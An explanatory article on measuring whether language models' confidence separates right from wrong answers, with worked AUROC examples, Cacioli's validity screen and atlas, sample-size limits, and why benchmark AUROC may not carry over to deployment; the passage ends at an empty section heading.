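# From benchmark confidence screening to reliability in deployment: what a language model's AUROC does and does not show

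## What is benchmark confidence screening, and what is it used to decide?

Benchmark confidence screening tests whether a language model tends to be more confident in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones. A developer asks the model a fixed set of questions with known answers, records an answer and a confidence value for each, and compares the values for correct and incorrect answers. The result helps the developer decide whether a working system could use the model's confidence to choose which answers to act on and which to withhold or pass to a person.

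Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, built an experimental version of such a system around a small open model with 2 billion parameters. The model answers questions, nearly all of them about a short passage that contains the answer. A separate score between 0 and 1 estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. The software accepts any answer that scores at or above 0.53 and sends the rest to a human reviewer. On 10,705 test questions, the model alone was right 81% of the time. The rule accepted 62% of the answers, and 95% of those were correct. Out of every thousand answers, about 620 go through without review, and about 30 of those are wrong. The reviewer reads the other 380, of which roughly 160 are wrong, and so catches most of the errors.

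The same arrangement works without a language model. The American Community Survey, a large household survey in the United States, uses a statistical program to assign industry and occupation codes to people's written descriptions of their work. According to a presentation hosted by the National Academies, the survey accepts the program's codes when both have probability scores above 88%. If either score falls below that, both codes go to a clerk.

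### Where the confidence value comes from

A confidence signal is any value used to indicate how likely an answer is to be correct. The simplest is verbalized confidence, in which the model is prompted to write a number from 0 to 100, or a phrase such as "fairly confident", along with its answer.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and it computes a probability for every candidate token before choosing the next one. Averaging the logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities over the answer gives a score that describes how probable the wording was at each step. As Alves and Vermeersch point out, no quantity in this process gives the probability that the answer as a whole is correct. Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness, and count how often the same answer comes back. This requires several runs for every question. The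 system described above instead uses a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Its designers trained the classifier on tens of thousands of graded answers, which requires both the labels and access to the model's internals.

Companies that sell access to their models through an interface often hide the models' internal values. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore favour verbalized confidence for comparing models from many developers, since it needs only a prompt and a single run. But this method depends on how well the model can judge its own answers.

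A statement about "the model's confidence" is incomplete unless it names the signal, because the signals are not interchangeable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, collected several signals from five Qwen2.5 models on the same questions. Verbalized confidence was almost unrelated to either sample agreement or an internal classifier, with a pooled rank correlation of .086 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. No signal has proved best in general. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), which tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions, a score taken from the first token of the answer separated right from wrong answers better than sample agreement did, and verbalized confidence came last. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), which tested models that mark students'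 short answers, self-reported confidence was the best calibrated. These two results concern different properties and different tasks, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the choice of measurement can reverse the ranking even when the answers stay the same. On 50 hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found differences too small to separate from chance and no signal reliable enough to decide alone when a model should abstain.

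### AUROC, worked by hand

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Researchers who study human and machine self-monitoring call the same quantity Type-2 AUROC.

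Suppose a model gives these six answers:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | correct |
| B | 90 | correct |
| C | 90 | wrong |
| D | 80 | correct |
| E | 75 | correct |
| F | 60 | wrong |

Four correct answers and two wrong ones make eight pairs. Against the wrong answer C, at 90, answer A wins, B ties, and D and E lose, for a total of 1.5. Against the wrong answer F, at 60, all four correct answers win, for a total of 4. The general formula is

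AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ (number of correct answers × number of wrong answers)

which here gives 5.5 ÷ 8, or about .69. A value of 1 would mean that every correct answer had higher confidence than every wrong one. Confidence that has nothing to do with correctness gives .5 on average.

### From a ranking to a decision

AUROC describes the whole ranking, but a working system needs a threshold, the confidence value at or above which it accepts an answer. Coverage is the share of questions whose answers the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. With a threshold of 80, the system in the example accepts A, B, C and D. Its coverage is four out of six, or 67%, and its selective risk is one out of four, or 25%. With a threshold of 95, it accepts only A, which lowers coverage to 17% and selective risk to zero. No threshold can accept B and reject C, because they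 have the same confidence value.

Developers often start from the error rate they can tolerate and check how much coverage remains. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* includes such a test with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on a set of science answers. The system could process about 20% of the marks automatically at a selective risk of 10%, and 11.5% at a risk of 5%. The best result at 5% for any model and signal was 19.5%, with a person still needed for the other 80.5%.

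Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at a confidence of 80 are right. The six answers above have an average confidence of about 82, but only 67% are correct, so the model is overconfident. AUROC does not measure this, because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Halving all six scores would make the model underconfident but leave the AUROC at .69. Conversely, a model that gave every answer a confidence of 67 would match its overall success rate almost exactly, but its AUROC would be .5 because every pair would tie.

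The experiment by Alves and Vermeersch produced something close to this second case. They also had the model state its own confidence, and they measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. The stated confidence had an error of .07, among the lowest of the eight methods. But it took only eight distinct values over more than 10,000 answers, and its AUROC was .57. No threshold on it reached 90% accuracy among the accepted answers. The classifier that the system used had a calibration error of .22 and an AUROC of .88. A standard correction cut its calibration error to .006 by stretching the scores along a smooth curve, without changing their order. No such correction exists for poor discrimination, because rescaling the scores this way cannot move a correct answer above a wrong one. This is the main argument for screening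 on AUROC first.

### What a benchmark supplies and what a deployment adds

The questions and answer key for a confidence screen can come from a benchmark such as MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Developers mostly use MMLU to report accuracy, but as ffrench-Constant and colleagues observe, readers cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a model's stated confidence is reliable. A small addition to the prompt turns MMLU into a confidence screen.

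Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, did this for 33 models. He drew 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six broad subject groups, and used one prompt, which asked for a letter from A to D and a confidence from 0 to 100. Each question opened a fresh conversation, and each model chose its most probable token at every step. Because only the model varies, a difference in AUROC on the same questions can be attributed to the models, at least under those conditions. The procedure also takes little work, since nobody has to write questions or grade answers by hand, and a developer can run it on a dozen candidates before building anything. The developer has little reason to build a threshold on the confidence of a model whose AUROC is near .5 under these conditions, but may want to look more closely at a model that reaches .8.

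None of this is fixed in deployment. Users decide what to ask and how often, and their questions may be vague or incomplete in ways that exam questions are not. There is usually no answer key, so somebody has to establish which answers were correct before anyone can compute an AUROC.

A benchmark also leaves out the consequences of errors. Alves and Vermeersch contrast a wrong entry in a patient's record, which is hard to reverse, with a mislabelled support ticket, which is easy to fix. The patient record calls for a strict threshold and a large review queue, and the support ticket for a looser threshold, even if the model and its AUROC are the same.

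Deployments also change over time, unlike a fixed benchmark. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of database migrations, changes to interface formats and updates to software tools.

### What deployment reliability covers

Deployment reliability is how consistently a system in actual use gives acceptable results, or defers when it should, over time. This definition draws heavily on engineering. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The claim applies to the whole system, including its data, software tools and human overseers. In their account, a system that detects that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the case to a person has behaved reliably.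 They also hold that somebody has to retest the affected parts when the model, prompt or workflow changes, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold.

Rabanser and colleagues turned such ideas into measurements for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. They surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous, and arrived at twelve metrics across four dimensions.

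| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | outcomes; types of action; order of actions; use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | tool faults; changes in the environment; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Can it recognise when it is likely to fail? | calibration; AUROC; Brier score |
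| Safety | How bad are the consequences when it fails? | compliance with constraints; severity of harm |

AUROC is one of the framework's twelve metrics, but it does not count toward the overall score. That score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. For predictability, it uses only the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), which reflects both calibration and discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Their printed formula for AUROC gives no credit for ties, in which a success and a failure have the same confidence. Under that formula, the six answers above would score .625 instead of .69, and a model that always stated the same confidence would score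 0 instead of .5. Verbalized confidence produces many ties, so readers should check the formula before comparing AUROCs from different papers.

The framework's results also show why one metric cannot replace the others. Across 15 models released over about two years, calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on a simulated customer-service benchmark, but not on a benchmark of general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. The trend in discrimination therefore depended on the benchmark, even before any real deployment.

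### The claim under examination

In the first version of the atlas, from April 2026, Cacioli called it "a benchmark-stage screening tool, not a deployment certification" and explicitly made no claim that its AUROC values carry over directly to deployment. A later version, which corrects or withdraws some of the original results, replaces "screening tool" with "description" but keeps "not a deployment certification". It limits all its claims to MMLU and the one prompt. The original wording is more useful to examine because a screening tool supports a decision, and a developer needs to know the limits of that decision.

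The disclaimer involves three separate questions. The first is whether the result transfers. If confidence has an AUROC of .80 on MMLU, will it have a similar AUROC on questions from a particular hospital or help desk? We can use statistics to identify what would have to stay the same for this to happen, and experiments to measure how often it does. The second is what further evaluation a developer would have to do on the intended use itself, with the complete system and a sample of its real questions. The third is about certification, and it is an institutional question because certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a defined object meets stated requirements.

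Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A model's AUROC could be the same at a help desk as on the benchmark, while the help desk's threshold still lets through more errors than the company can accept. If a careful evaluation found this problem and the company chose a better threshold, the system would still be uncertified, because no independent body had examined it. A certificate covers the requirements its issuer checked, which may not include AUROC.

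## What does a benchmark screen measure, and how firm are its results?

A benchmark AUROC can carry over to a hospital or a help desk only if it is sound on the benchmark itself. Cacioli's validity screen checks whether a confidence signal varies with correctness at all. A developer runs it before reading AUROC or any other confidence metric. Both the screen and Cacioli's 33-model atlas depend on the questions a model gets wrong, and capable models get few benchmark questions wrong.

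*Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) takes the idea of the screen from clinical personality tests. True-or-false questionnaires such as the MMPI-3 include scales that show whether a person has answered "true" to everything or denied every problem. If so, the clinician does not interpret the other scores. A language model can produce a similar pattern by being confident about almost every answer, or about almost none. Cacioli borrows the order of the checks and the names of the scales, but does not claim that models have personalities. The procedure below comes from version 2 (November 2026), which corrects and replaces version 1 and two companion papers.

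### The table and its rates

The screen uses two facts about each question: whether the answer was correct and whether the model's confidence was high or low. In the simplest case, the model either keeps its answer, which counts as high confidence, or withdraws it, which counts as low. If the model's confidence is recorded as a value from 0 to 100, the developer first has to split the values at a cut point, and the choice of cut point can change the verdict. The developer also excludes questions the model declined to answer and confidence values the software filled in by default.

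The remaining answers go into a table with four cells. The published rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model that answered 452 questions, correspond to these counts:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kept (high confidence) | 406 | 23 |
| Withdrawn (low confidence) | 14 | 9 |
| Total | 420 | 32 |

The first rate, L, is the share of wrong answers that the model kept. Here it is 23 ÷ 32, or .719. The second, Fp, is the share of correct answers that the model withdrew, which is 14 ÷ 420, or .033. The third compares how often the model withdrew correct answers with how often it withdrew wrong ones:

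RBS = Fp − (1 − L) = .033 − .281 = −.248

A negative RBS means that the model withdraws wrong answers more often than correct ones, as it should. Zero means that it withdraws both equally often, and a positive value means that it withdraws correct answers more often than wrong ones.

When confidence has only two levels, RBS and AUROC carry the same information:

AUROC = (1 − RBS) ÷ 2 = .624

Counting pairs gives the same AUROC. There are 420 × 32 = 13,440 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. A pair counts as one if the model kept the correct answer and withdrew the wrong one, which happens in 406 × 9 = 3,654 pairs. It counts as half if the model treated both answers the same way, which happens in 9,464 pairs. The total is 8,386 out of 13,440, or .624.

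The screen contains no new statistics, as Cacioli acknowledges, but it is useful because it reports L and Fp separately. A model that keeps every answer and a model that withdraws every answer both have an AUROC of .5, and a model that keeps and withdraws at random will be close to .5. A developer would respond differently to each. If the model keeps everything, a prompt that makes low confidence easier to express may help. If it withdraws everything, a different threshold may help. If it chooses at random, its choices contain no information about which answers are correct.

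### From the rates to a verdict

The screen then compares each rate with a threshold. A rate past its threshold counts against the model, but the verdict is Invalid only if the 95% interval around the rate also lies entirely past a second limit. These second limits, which Cacioli calls interval guards, prevent a small sample from producing an Invalid verdict when a rate is just past its threshold.

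| Rate | Threshold | Invalid if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fp | .50 or higher | the interval's lower end is above .40 | Indeterminate |
| L | .95 or higher | the interval's lower end is above .90 | Indeterminate |
| RBS | above 0 | the whole interval is above 0 | Indeterminate |

If no rate crosses its threshold and the whole interval for RBS is below zero, the verdict is Valid. If no rate crosses its threshold but the interval includes zero, the verdict is Indeterminate, because the data do not show that the model's confidence tracks correctness. The screen computes L only for models with at least ten errors and Fp only for models with at least ten correct answers, and it needs both L and Fp to compute RBS. A model with no flags but too few errors or correct answers for RBS gets a fourth verdict, Uncertifiable.

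For Sonnet 4.6, the RBS interval runs from −.421 to −.120, and neither L nor Fp is near its threshold, so the verdict is Valid. That verdict does not show that the model judges its own answers well. The model withdrew 9 of its 32 errors, but also 14 correct answers. A system that accepted only the answers the model kept would be right 94.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% if it accepted all of them.

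The thresholds mark points where a signal is plainly of little use, and Cacioli did not derive them from the consequences of errors in any deployment. At an L of .95, the model withdraws only one error in 20, and at an Fp of .50, it withdraws half of its correct answers.

The requirement that RBS be clearly negative is a late addition. Before it, a model passed if it showed none of the bad patterns, and a model that kept 80% of its answers at random passed in about half of Cacioli's simulations. He ran 2,000 simulated tests for each of 11 kinds of behaviour, with 500 questions and either 40 or 150 errors. Four of them show how the current rules behave near the boundaries:

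| Simulated behaviour | Share kept: correct / wrong | 40 errors: Valid / Invalid | 150 errors: Valid / Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% / 80% | 3% / 2% | 2% / 3% |
| Nearly blanket confidence | 97% / 97% | 4% / 30% | 3% / 91% |
| Weak self-monitoring | 90% / 75% | 77% / 0% | 99% / 0% |
| Weakly inverted | 85% / 95% | 0% / 40% | 0% / 92% |

Nearly all of the remaining tests came out Indeterminate. So the screen rarely passes a useless signal, but with 40 errors its result is often inconclusive. It misses almost a quarter of the weak but real signals and most of the nearly blanket ones. Forty errors is typical, because a model with the battery's median accuracy of 92% would make that many on 500 questions.

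### Why blanket confidence takes 35 to 139 errors to establish

The error requirement follows from the interval guard on L. The screen uses the Wilson interval, a standard 95% range for a proportion. If a model keeps all of its *n* errors, L is 1 and the lower end of the interval has a simple form:

lower end = *n* ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

The constant is the square of 1.96, the multiplier for a 95% interval. The lower end of the interval is .899 with 34 errors, just short of the required .90, and .901 with 35. If a model keeps slightly fewer of its errors, its L is closer to .90, so the interval must be narrower, which takes more errors. Cacioli calculates that the requirement is 71 errors at an L of .97, 97 at .96 and 139 at .95.

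Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro falls below these numbers. It kept 23 of its 24 errors, an L of .958, but the interval extends down to .798. The verdict is Indeterminate because the data are also compatible with a model that withdraws about one error in five.

A developer planning a screen has to start with the number of errors needed and work out how many questions will produce them. More accurate models need more questions, or harder ones. A model that is right 95% of the time needs about 700 questions to make 35 errors and about 2,800 to make 139. In Cacioli's main test, ten of the 20 models made fewer than 35 errors on 452 questions.

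The Wilson interval is a sound choice. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true accuracies and checked how often different intervals contained the true value. The Wilson interval did so about as often as its stated confidence level, even in small samples. The usual textbook 95% interval, which assumes a bell-shaped sampling error, contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed data, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

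### The verdicts on 20 models

The main test of the screen uses questions modelled on psychology experiments, which Cacioli (2026) put to 20 models in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*. One question asks whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. Another says that all 30 students passed, and asks whether the statement "Some students passed" is technically true or false. After each answer, the model chooses whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it is correct. The screen uses only the choice to keep or withdraw. Version 2 covers 452 two-choice questions on learning, self-monitoring, social reasoning, attention and executive function, and leaves out 72 free-text questions because their grading was unreliable.

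| Verdict | Models | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid (1) | DeepSeek-R1 | withdrew 95% of its correct answers |
| Indeterminate (4) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | kept 96% of their errors, but made only 24 and 27 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 nano | crossed no threshold, but showed no measurable link between keeping an answer and being right |
| Valid (15) | the other 15 | kept between 40% and 90% of their errors, and withdrew errors more often than correct answers |

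DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was the most accurate of the 20. It withdrew all six of its wrong answers, but it also withdrew 422 of its 446 correct ones, leaving 24 answers, all correct. The verdict rests on Fp alone and means that the keep-or-withdraw choice is unusable as a filter, because it would discard nearly every answer. Six errors are too few to tell whether R1 withdraws wrong answers more readily than correct ones.

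The Valid group includes some very weak filters. Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew only three answers, all of them wrong. That is enough to link withdrawal to error, so the model passes, but it kept its other 27 wrong answers. Its AUROC is .55, and removing the three answers raises accuracy only from 93.4% to 94.0%. The battery paper had described this model's behaviour as "blanket confidence", its label for any model that kept at least 95% of its answers. The two descriptions are compatible, because a Valid verdict means that the signal contains some information about correctness. A developer still has to find out whether it contains enough to be useful.

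A simpler test would have picked out the same five models. Cacioli notes that they are exactly the ones for which the correlation between keeping an answer and being correct was not significantly positive. This follows from the rules, because a model cannot be Valid without a clearly negative RBS. The screen adds an explanation of why a model failed. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro needs a longer test, while R1 needs to be asked in a different way.

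To test whether the verdicts were stable, Cacioli took 1,000 random halves of each model's questions and screened each half. Only 6 of the 20 models got their original verdict in at least 90% of the halves. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had the strongest link between keeping and correctness of all 20, but its verdict recurred in only 58% of halves. The screen requires at least ten errors, and GLM-5 made only 20 in total. A random half of the questions contains at least ten of them about 59% of the time, which almost exactly explains the 58%. Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, made more than enough errors (138), but the upper end of its RBS interval was just below zero, at −.012, and its verdict recurred in only 27% of halves. A firm verdict therefore requires both enough errors and a rate well away from every boundary.

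These results apply to the keep-or-withdraw question, and a model's verdict can be different when the prompt asks for a number.

### How far the screen itself has been tested

For *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) publicly registered his hypotheses before giving 524 trivia questions to seven small open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. He predicted that at least four would be Invalid when asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, and all seven were. On average, the models gave a confidence of 95 or more on 91.7% of answers. Two of them never went below 50, the study's cut point, on more than 500 questions. Every model got the same verdict on both halves of the questions, which fits the pattern in the battery that the screen is stable when a signal is extreme.

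The same models had AUROCs between .53 and .68, so their few lower confidence ratings contained some information about correctness. Cacioli argued that a working system cannot act on a signal that is identical for 97% of its inputs. In his later paper, he treats ranking quality as a separate question, to be judged after the screen by AUROC on the original confidence numbers. The later position is more useful to developers because they can often choose a threshold higher than 50.

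This study used an earlier set of rules. The thresholds and interval-guard limits are essentially the same in version 2, but the minimum of ten answers, the treatment of declined questions and the requirement that RBS be clearly negative came later. Cacioli settled these changes on the same data he then classified. He lists each change with its reason and says an error or a failure found in review prompted it. The 20 verdicts describe how those models fare under the amended rules, but they don't validate the rules, because no one has yet tested them on new keep-or-withdraw data.

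There is also no evidence that a verdict predicts how well a confidence signal works in practice. Version 1 claimed that the verdicts predicted selective prediction, which is how much a system's accuracy improves when it withholds low-confidence answers. But Cacioli had computed both from the same questions and largely the same keep-or-withdraw choices. When confidence has only two levels, RBS and AUROC are two forms of the same quantity, so the two results were bound to agree. Version 2 withdraws the claim. A proper test would screen a model on one set of questions and measure how well its confidence signal filters answers on another.

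The screen, the battery and the atlas are all preprints by Cacioli, an independent researcher in Melbourne without outside funding. Version 2 of the screen corrects data errors that had produced some of version 1's most striking results. He has released the data and code, so others can check the figures. The algebra in the screen does not depend on any data, but no other group has yet replicated the particular verdicts and rankings.

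### What repeats in the atlas

Unlike the battery, the atlas uses confidence values from 0 to 100. For its first version, Cacioli (2026, *Domain-level metacognitive monitoring in frontier LLMs*) sorted 56 of the 57 MMLU subjects into the six groups by his own judgement. The groups are applied and professional knowledge (such as law, medicine and accounting), factual recall, formal reasoning (such as algebra and logic), humanities, natural science, and social and moral questions. Twelve of the 33 models did not finish the 1,500 questions, and the shortest run has 598.

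For all six groups combined, AUROC ranges from .498 for Gemma 3 1B, which is chance, to .806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemma 3 1B gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of questions. These overall figures are quite consistent across different sets of MMLU questions. In version 2, the AUROCs from one random half of the questions correlate .868 with those from the other half across the 33 models. Cacioli also gave 20 of the models a separate sample of 500 MMLU questions, only 71 of which were in the atlas, and their AUROCs in the two samples correlate .88. A developer can use these figures to judge whether a model belongs near the top or the bottom of this list on MMLU.

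An overall AUROC depends on both a model's answers and its confidence, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better self-monitoring. Google's Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of .57, and the newer Gemma 4 31B had .77. The first version of the atlas described this as a dramatic improvement in self-monitoring, but the second points out that a gain of this size can come from removing errors alone. In the earlier worked example with six answers, C was wrong at a confidence of 90, and the AUROC was .69. If a better model gave the same six confidence values but got C right, the only remaining error would be F, at 60, and the AUROC would rise to 1.

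Among the six groups, mean AUROC across models in version 2 is highest for applied and professional knowledge (.750) and lowest for formal reasoning (.655) and natural science (.662). The other three groups lie in between and are too close to rank. Accuracy does not explain this order, since in version 1 the models' confidence best distinguished right answers from wrong ones on applied questions, where the models were least accurate.

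This ordering is an average with many exceptions. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was only .164 across the models in the first version. All the models also answered the same questions, so averaging over 33 models reduces the noise from each model's particular errors but cannot show whether another 250 science questions would have given the same result. Cacioli names this as the main open question and suggests using a benchmark that shares no questions with this one. The groups may not mean much either, because subjects within a group were no more alike in their AUROCs than subjects from different groups.

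### Why one model's profile does not repeat

A developer building a legal or scientific tool would want more specific results than an average over models. The atlas appears to provide them, with six AUROCs for each model that show where its confidence is most informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are the most uneven, at .889 on applied knowledge and .485 on science. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the model's confidence is an excellent guide on applied knowledge but useless on science.

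To test whether the profiles are reliable, Cacioli split each model's questions in half within every group and computed the six AUROCs for each half. If they were reliable, a group that was high in one half would be high in the other. The typical correlation between a model's two profiles is only about .16. It is low partly because each profile uses half the questions, but the usual correction for that (the Spearman–Brown formula) raises it only to about .27.

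The small number of errors explains this. A group has 250 questions, but in the median case the model got only 20 of them wrong. The 20 wrong and 230 correct answers make 4,600 pairs, but each wrong answer appears in 230 of them, so one unusual error changes 230 comparisons at once.

A formula by the statistician Robert Newcombe, which *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* uses for medical studies, gives the size of the effect. For an AUROC of *C* on *N* questions, the standard error is the square root of

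*C*(1 − *C*) × [1 + (*N*/2 − 1) × ((1 − *C*)/(2 − *C*) + *C*/(1 + *C*))] ÷ (number correct × number wrong)

With *C* = .70, *N* = 250 and 20 errors, the term in square brackets is about 80.7, and the whole expression is .21 × 80.7 ÷ 4,600, or .0037. Its square root is .061. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times that amount in each direction, or about ±.12, so it runs from .58 to .82. The atlas's bootstrap intervals have a median width of .202, or about ±.10. On either estimate, a result of .70 could reflect a weak signal or one of the best in the atlas.

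Comparing two groups is harder still, because both AUROCs are uncertain. With 20 errors in each group, the difference in AUROC has a margin of about ±.17, while the average gap between applied knowledge and formal reasoning is less than .10. If a single model had exactly this average gap, the test would usually fail to detect it and might even show the reverse. Averaging over 33 models reduces the noise enough for the gap to appear, so the ordering of the groups can be fairly stable even though the individual profiles are not.

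Despite the low correlation, some models may well discriminate better in some subjects than in others, but tests of this size cannot reliably show which.

The science result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an extreme case. The model did not finish its run, and its AUROC of .485 comes from 171 science questions with only seven errors. The published bootstrap interval is nevertheless very narrow, from .469 to .497. The first version concluded that the difference between science and applied knowledge was genuine because their intervals did not overlap. The published figures fit a simple case in which all seven errors had the same top confidence value as 159 of the 164 correct answers, while the other five correct answers had lower values. The bootstrap can only redraw errors the model actually made, so in that case every resample would contain seven highly confident errors and the AUROC would barely vary.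 But if one of the seven errors had instead had low confidence, the AUROC could have been .56, and with two it could have been .63. Bowyer and colleagues showed that the bootstrap works poorly for accuracy in small samples, and the same problem appears to affect AUROC here.

Newcombe's formula gives the science figure a margin of about ±.22. The gap of .40 between the two groups is likely to be an overestimate, because it stood out as the widest of 495 uncertain gaps (33 models, each with 15 pairs among its six groups). Even with that margin, the gap would be convincing if someone had chosen this model and these groups in advance.

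Many other entries also rest on few errors. According to the error counts in version 2, 28 of the 198 combinations of model and group have fewer than ten errors, the minimum the validity screen requires to compute L. GLM-5's highest AUROC, .818 on humanities, is based on three errors.

Researchers who test medical prediction models have dealt with the same problem for longer. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warn that small studies lead to misleading claims about how models compare. They cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it for estimating AUROC. Only eight of the atlas's 198 combinations meet the equivalent minimum of 100 errors and 100 correct answers, all from three weak models, Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-5.4 nano. In simulations of a test for blood clots, *External validation of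 clinical prediction models* found that studies with about 100 cases gave intervals averaging .09 wide, less than half the atlas's median width. Riley and colleagues regard the rule as only a starting point and recommend calculating the sample size for each study. For an AUROC of .70 and an error rate of 8%, a margin of ±.05 would take about 1,400 questions per group, or 8,400 in all.

The overall AUROCs are based on more errors but are still imprecise. Opus 4.6 made 74 errors in 1,500 questions, so its AUROC of .806 has a margin of error of about ±.05. At least ten other models have AUROCs within that range. Comparing two models directly would be somewhat more precise than this margin suggests, because all the models answered the same questions, but the order at the top of the list is still uncertain.

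The first version of the atlas ended with the advice to "screen before you interpret, profile before you deploy". It used the profile to indicate where a model's confidence was stronger or weaker, to be followed by an evaluation on the target task. But it already reported a typical correlation of only .184 between the two halves of a profile. Version 2 advises against relying on a single model's profile. Cacioli draws a comparison with clinical practice, where a psychologist interprets a score on one part of a test only if that score is reliable enough, and says most profiles do not meet this standard at the current number of questions. A developer choosing a model for legal work therefore has little reason to prefer one candidate over another because of its applied-knowledge score in the atlas.

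## Why can AUROC change when only the questions change?

More questions would make a benchmark AUROC more precise, but it would still be the AUROC for that benchmark's questions. If users ask different kinds of question, or the same kinds in different proportions, the same model with the same prompt can have a much higher or lower AUROC.

### A worked example

Suppose a model receives two types of question. It gets 95% of type A questions right and always gives them a confidence of 95. It gets 50% of type B questions right and always gives them a confidence of 70. Within each type, correct and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so the AUROC for each type alone is .50.

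Now suppose a benchmark contains 100 questions of each type. The model gives 145 correct answers (95 on type A and 50 on type B) and 55 wrong ones (5 and 50), which make 7,975 pairs:

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| type A | type A | 475 | tie | 237.5 |
| type A | type B | 4,750 | win | 4,750 |
| type B | type A | 250 | loss | 0 |
| type B | type B | 2,500 | tie | 1,250 |

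The total credit is 6,237.5, so the AUROC is 6,237.5 ÷ 7,975, or .78. All of the discrimination comes from pairs with one question of each type. The model's confidence separates easy questions from hard ones and contains no other information about correctness.

The AUROC therefore depends on how many questions of each type there are:

| Share of type A | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | .50 |
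| 80% | 86% | .80 |
| 50% | 72.5% | .78 |
| 20% | 59% | .65 |
| 0% | 50% | .50 |

A help desk that receives only type B questions would get no benefit from a confidence signal that scored .78 on the benchmark. For two types like these, the calculation reduces to

AUROC = ½ + *a*(1 − *a*)(*p*A − *p*B) ÷ [2*P*(1 − *P*)]

where *a* is the share of type A questions, *p*A and *p*B are the accuracies on the two types, and *P* is the overall accuracy. If there is only one type, *a*(1 − *a*) is zero and the AUROC is .50. The confidence values do not appear in the formula because AUROC depends only on their order.

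*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021), a medical statistics paper, defines a prediction error modifier as a variable associated with the size of a model's errors. Question type is an example. If such a variable is distributed differently in two populations, the model's measured performance can differ between them, even if the relationship between patients' features and outcomes is the same in both.

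Real models show differences of this kind between subjects, as the averages in the MMLU atlas suggest. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), the verbalized confidence of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had an AUROC of .70 on psychology questions and .58 on law questions. The reported uncertainty was less than .02 for each figure, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The model may be worse at judging its own answers in law, or the law questions may vary less in difficulty.

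### When the benchmark is too uniform

A benchmark can also make a confidence signal look worse than it would be in use. If the benchmark contained only type B questions, the signal's AUROC would be .50. A developer might then reject the signal, even though its AUROC would be .78 in a deployment with equal numbers of both types.

The same thing happens when difficulty varies gradually. Stern (2021), in *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, derived formulas for the AUROC of medical risk scores under several distributions of risk. If the true chances are spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value, the formula is

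AUROC = ½ + (highest − lowest) ÷ [12*m*(1 − *m*)]

where *m* is the average chance. To apply this to a language model, imagine one that knows its exact chance of being right on every question and gives that as its confidence. On a benchmark where the chances run from .70 to .80, its AUROC is only .54. If users' questions have chances from .50 to 1, the AUROC is .72. The accuracy is 75% in both cases, and the calibration is perfect in both. On the benchmark, the model could only do better if it could foresee which particular answers would be wrong.

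A low AUROC on a narrow benchmark is therefore weak evidence against a confidence signal. A developer should check how much the questions vary in difficulty before ruling out a model on this basis.

### When AUROC stays the same

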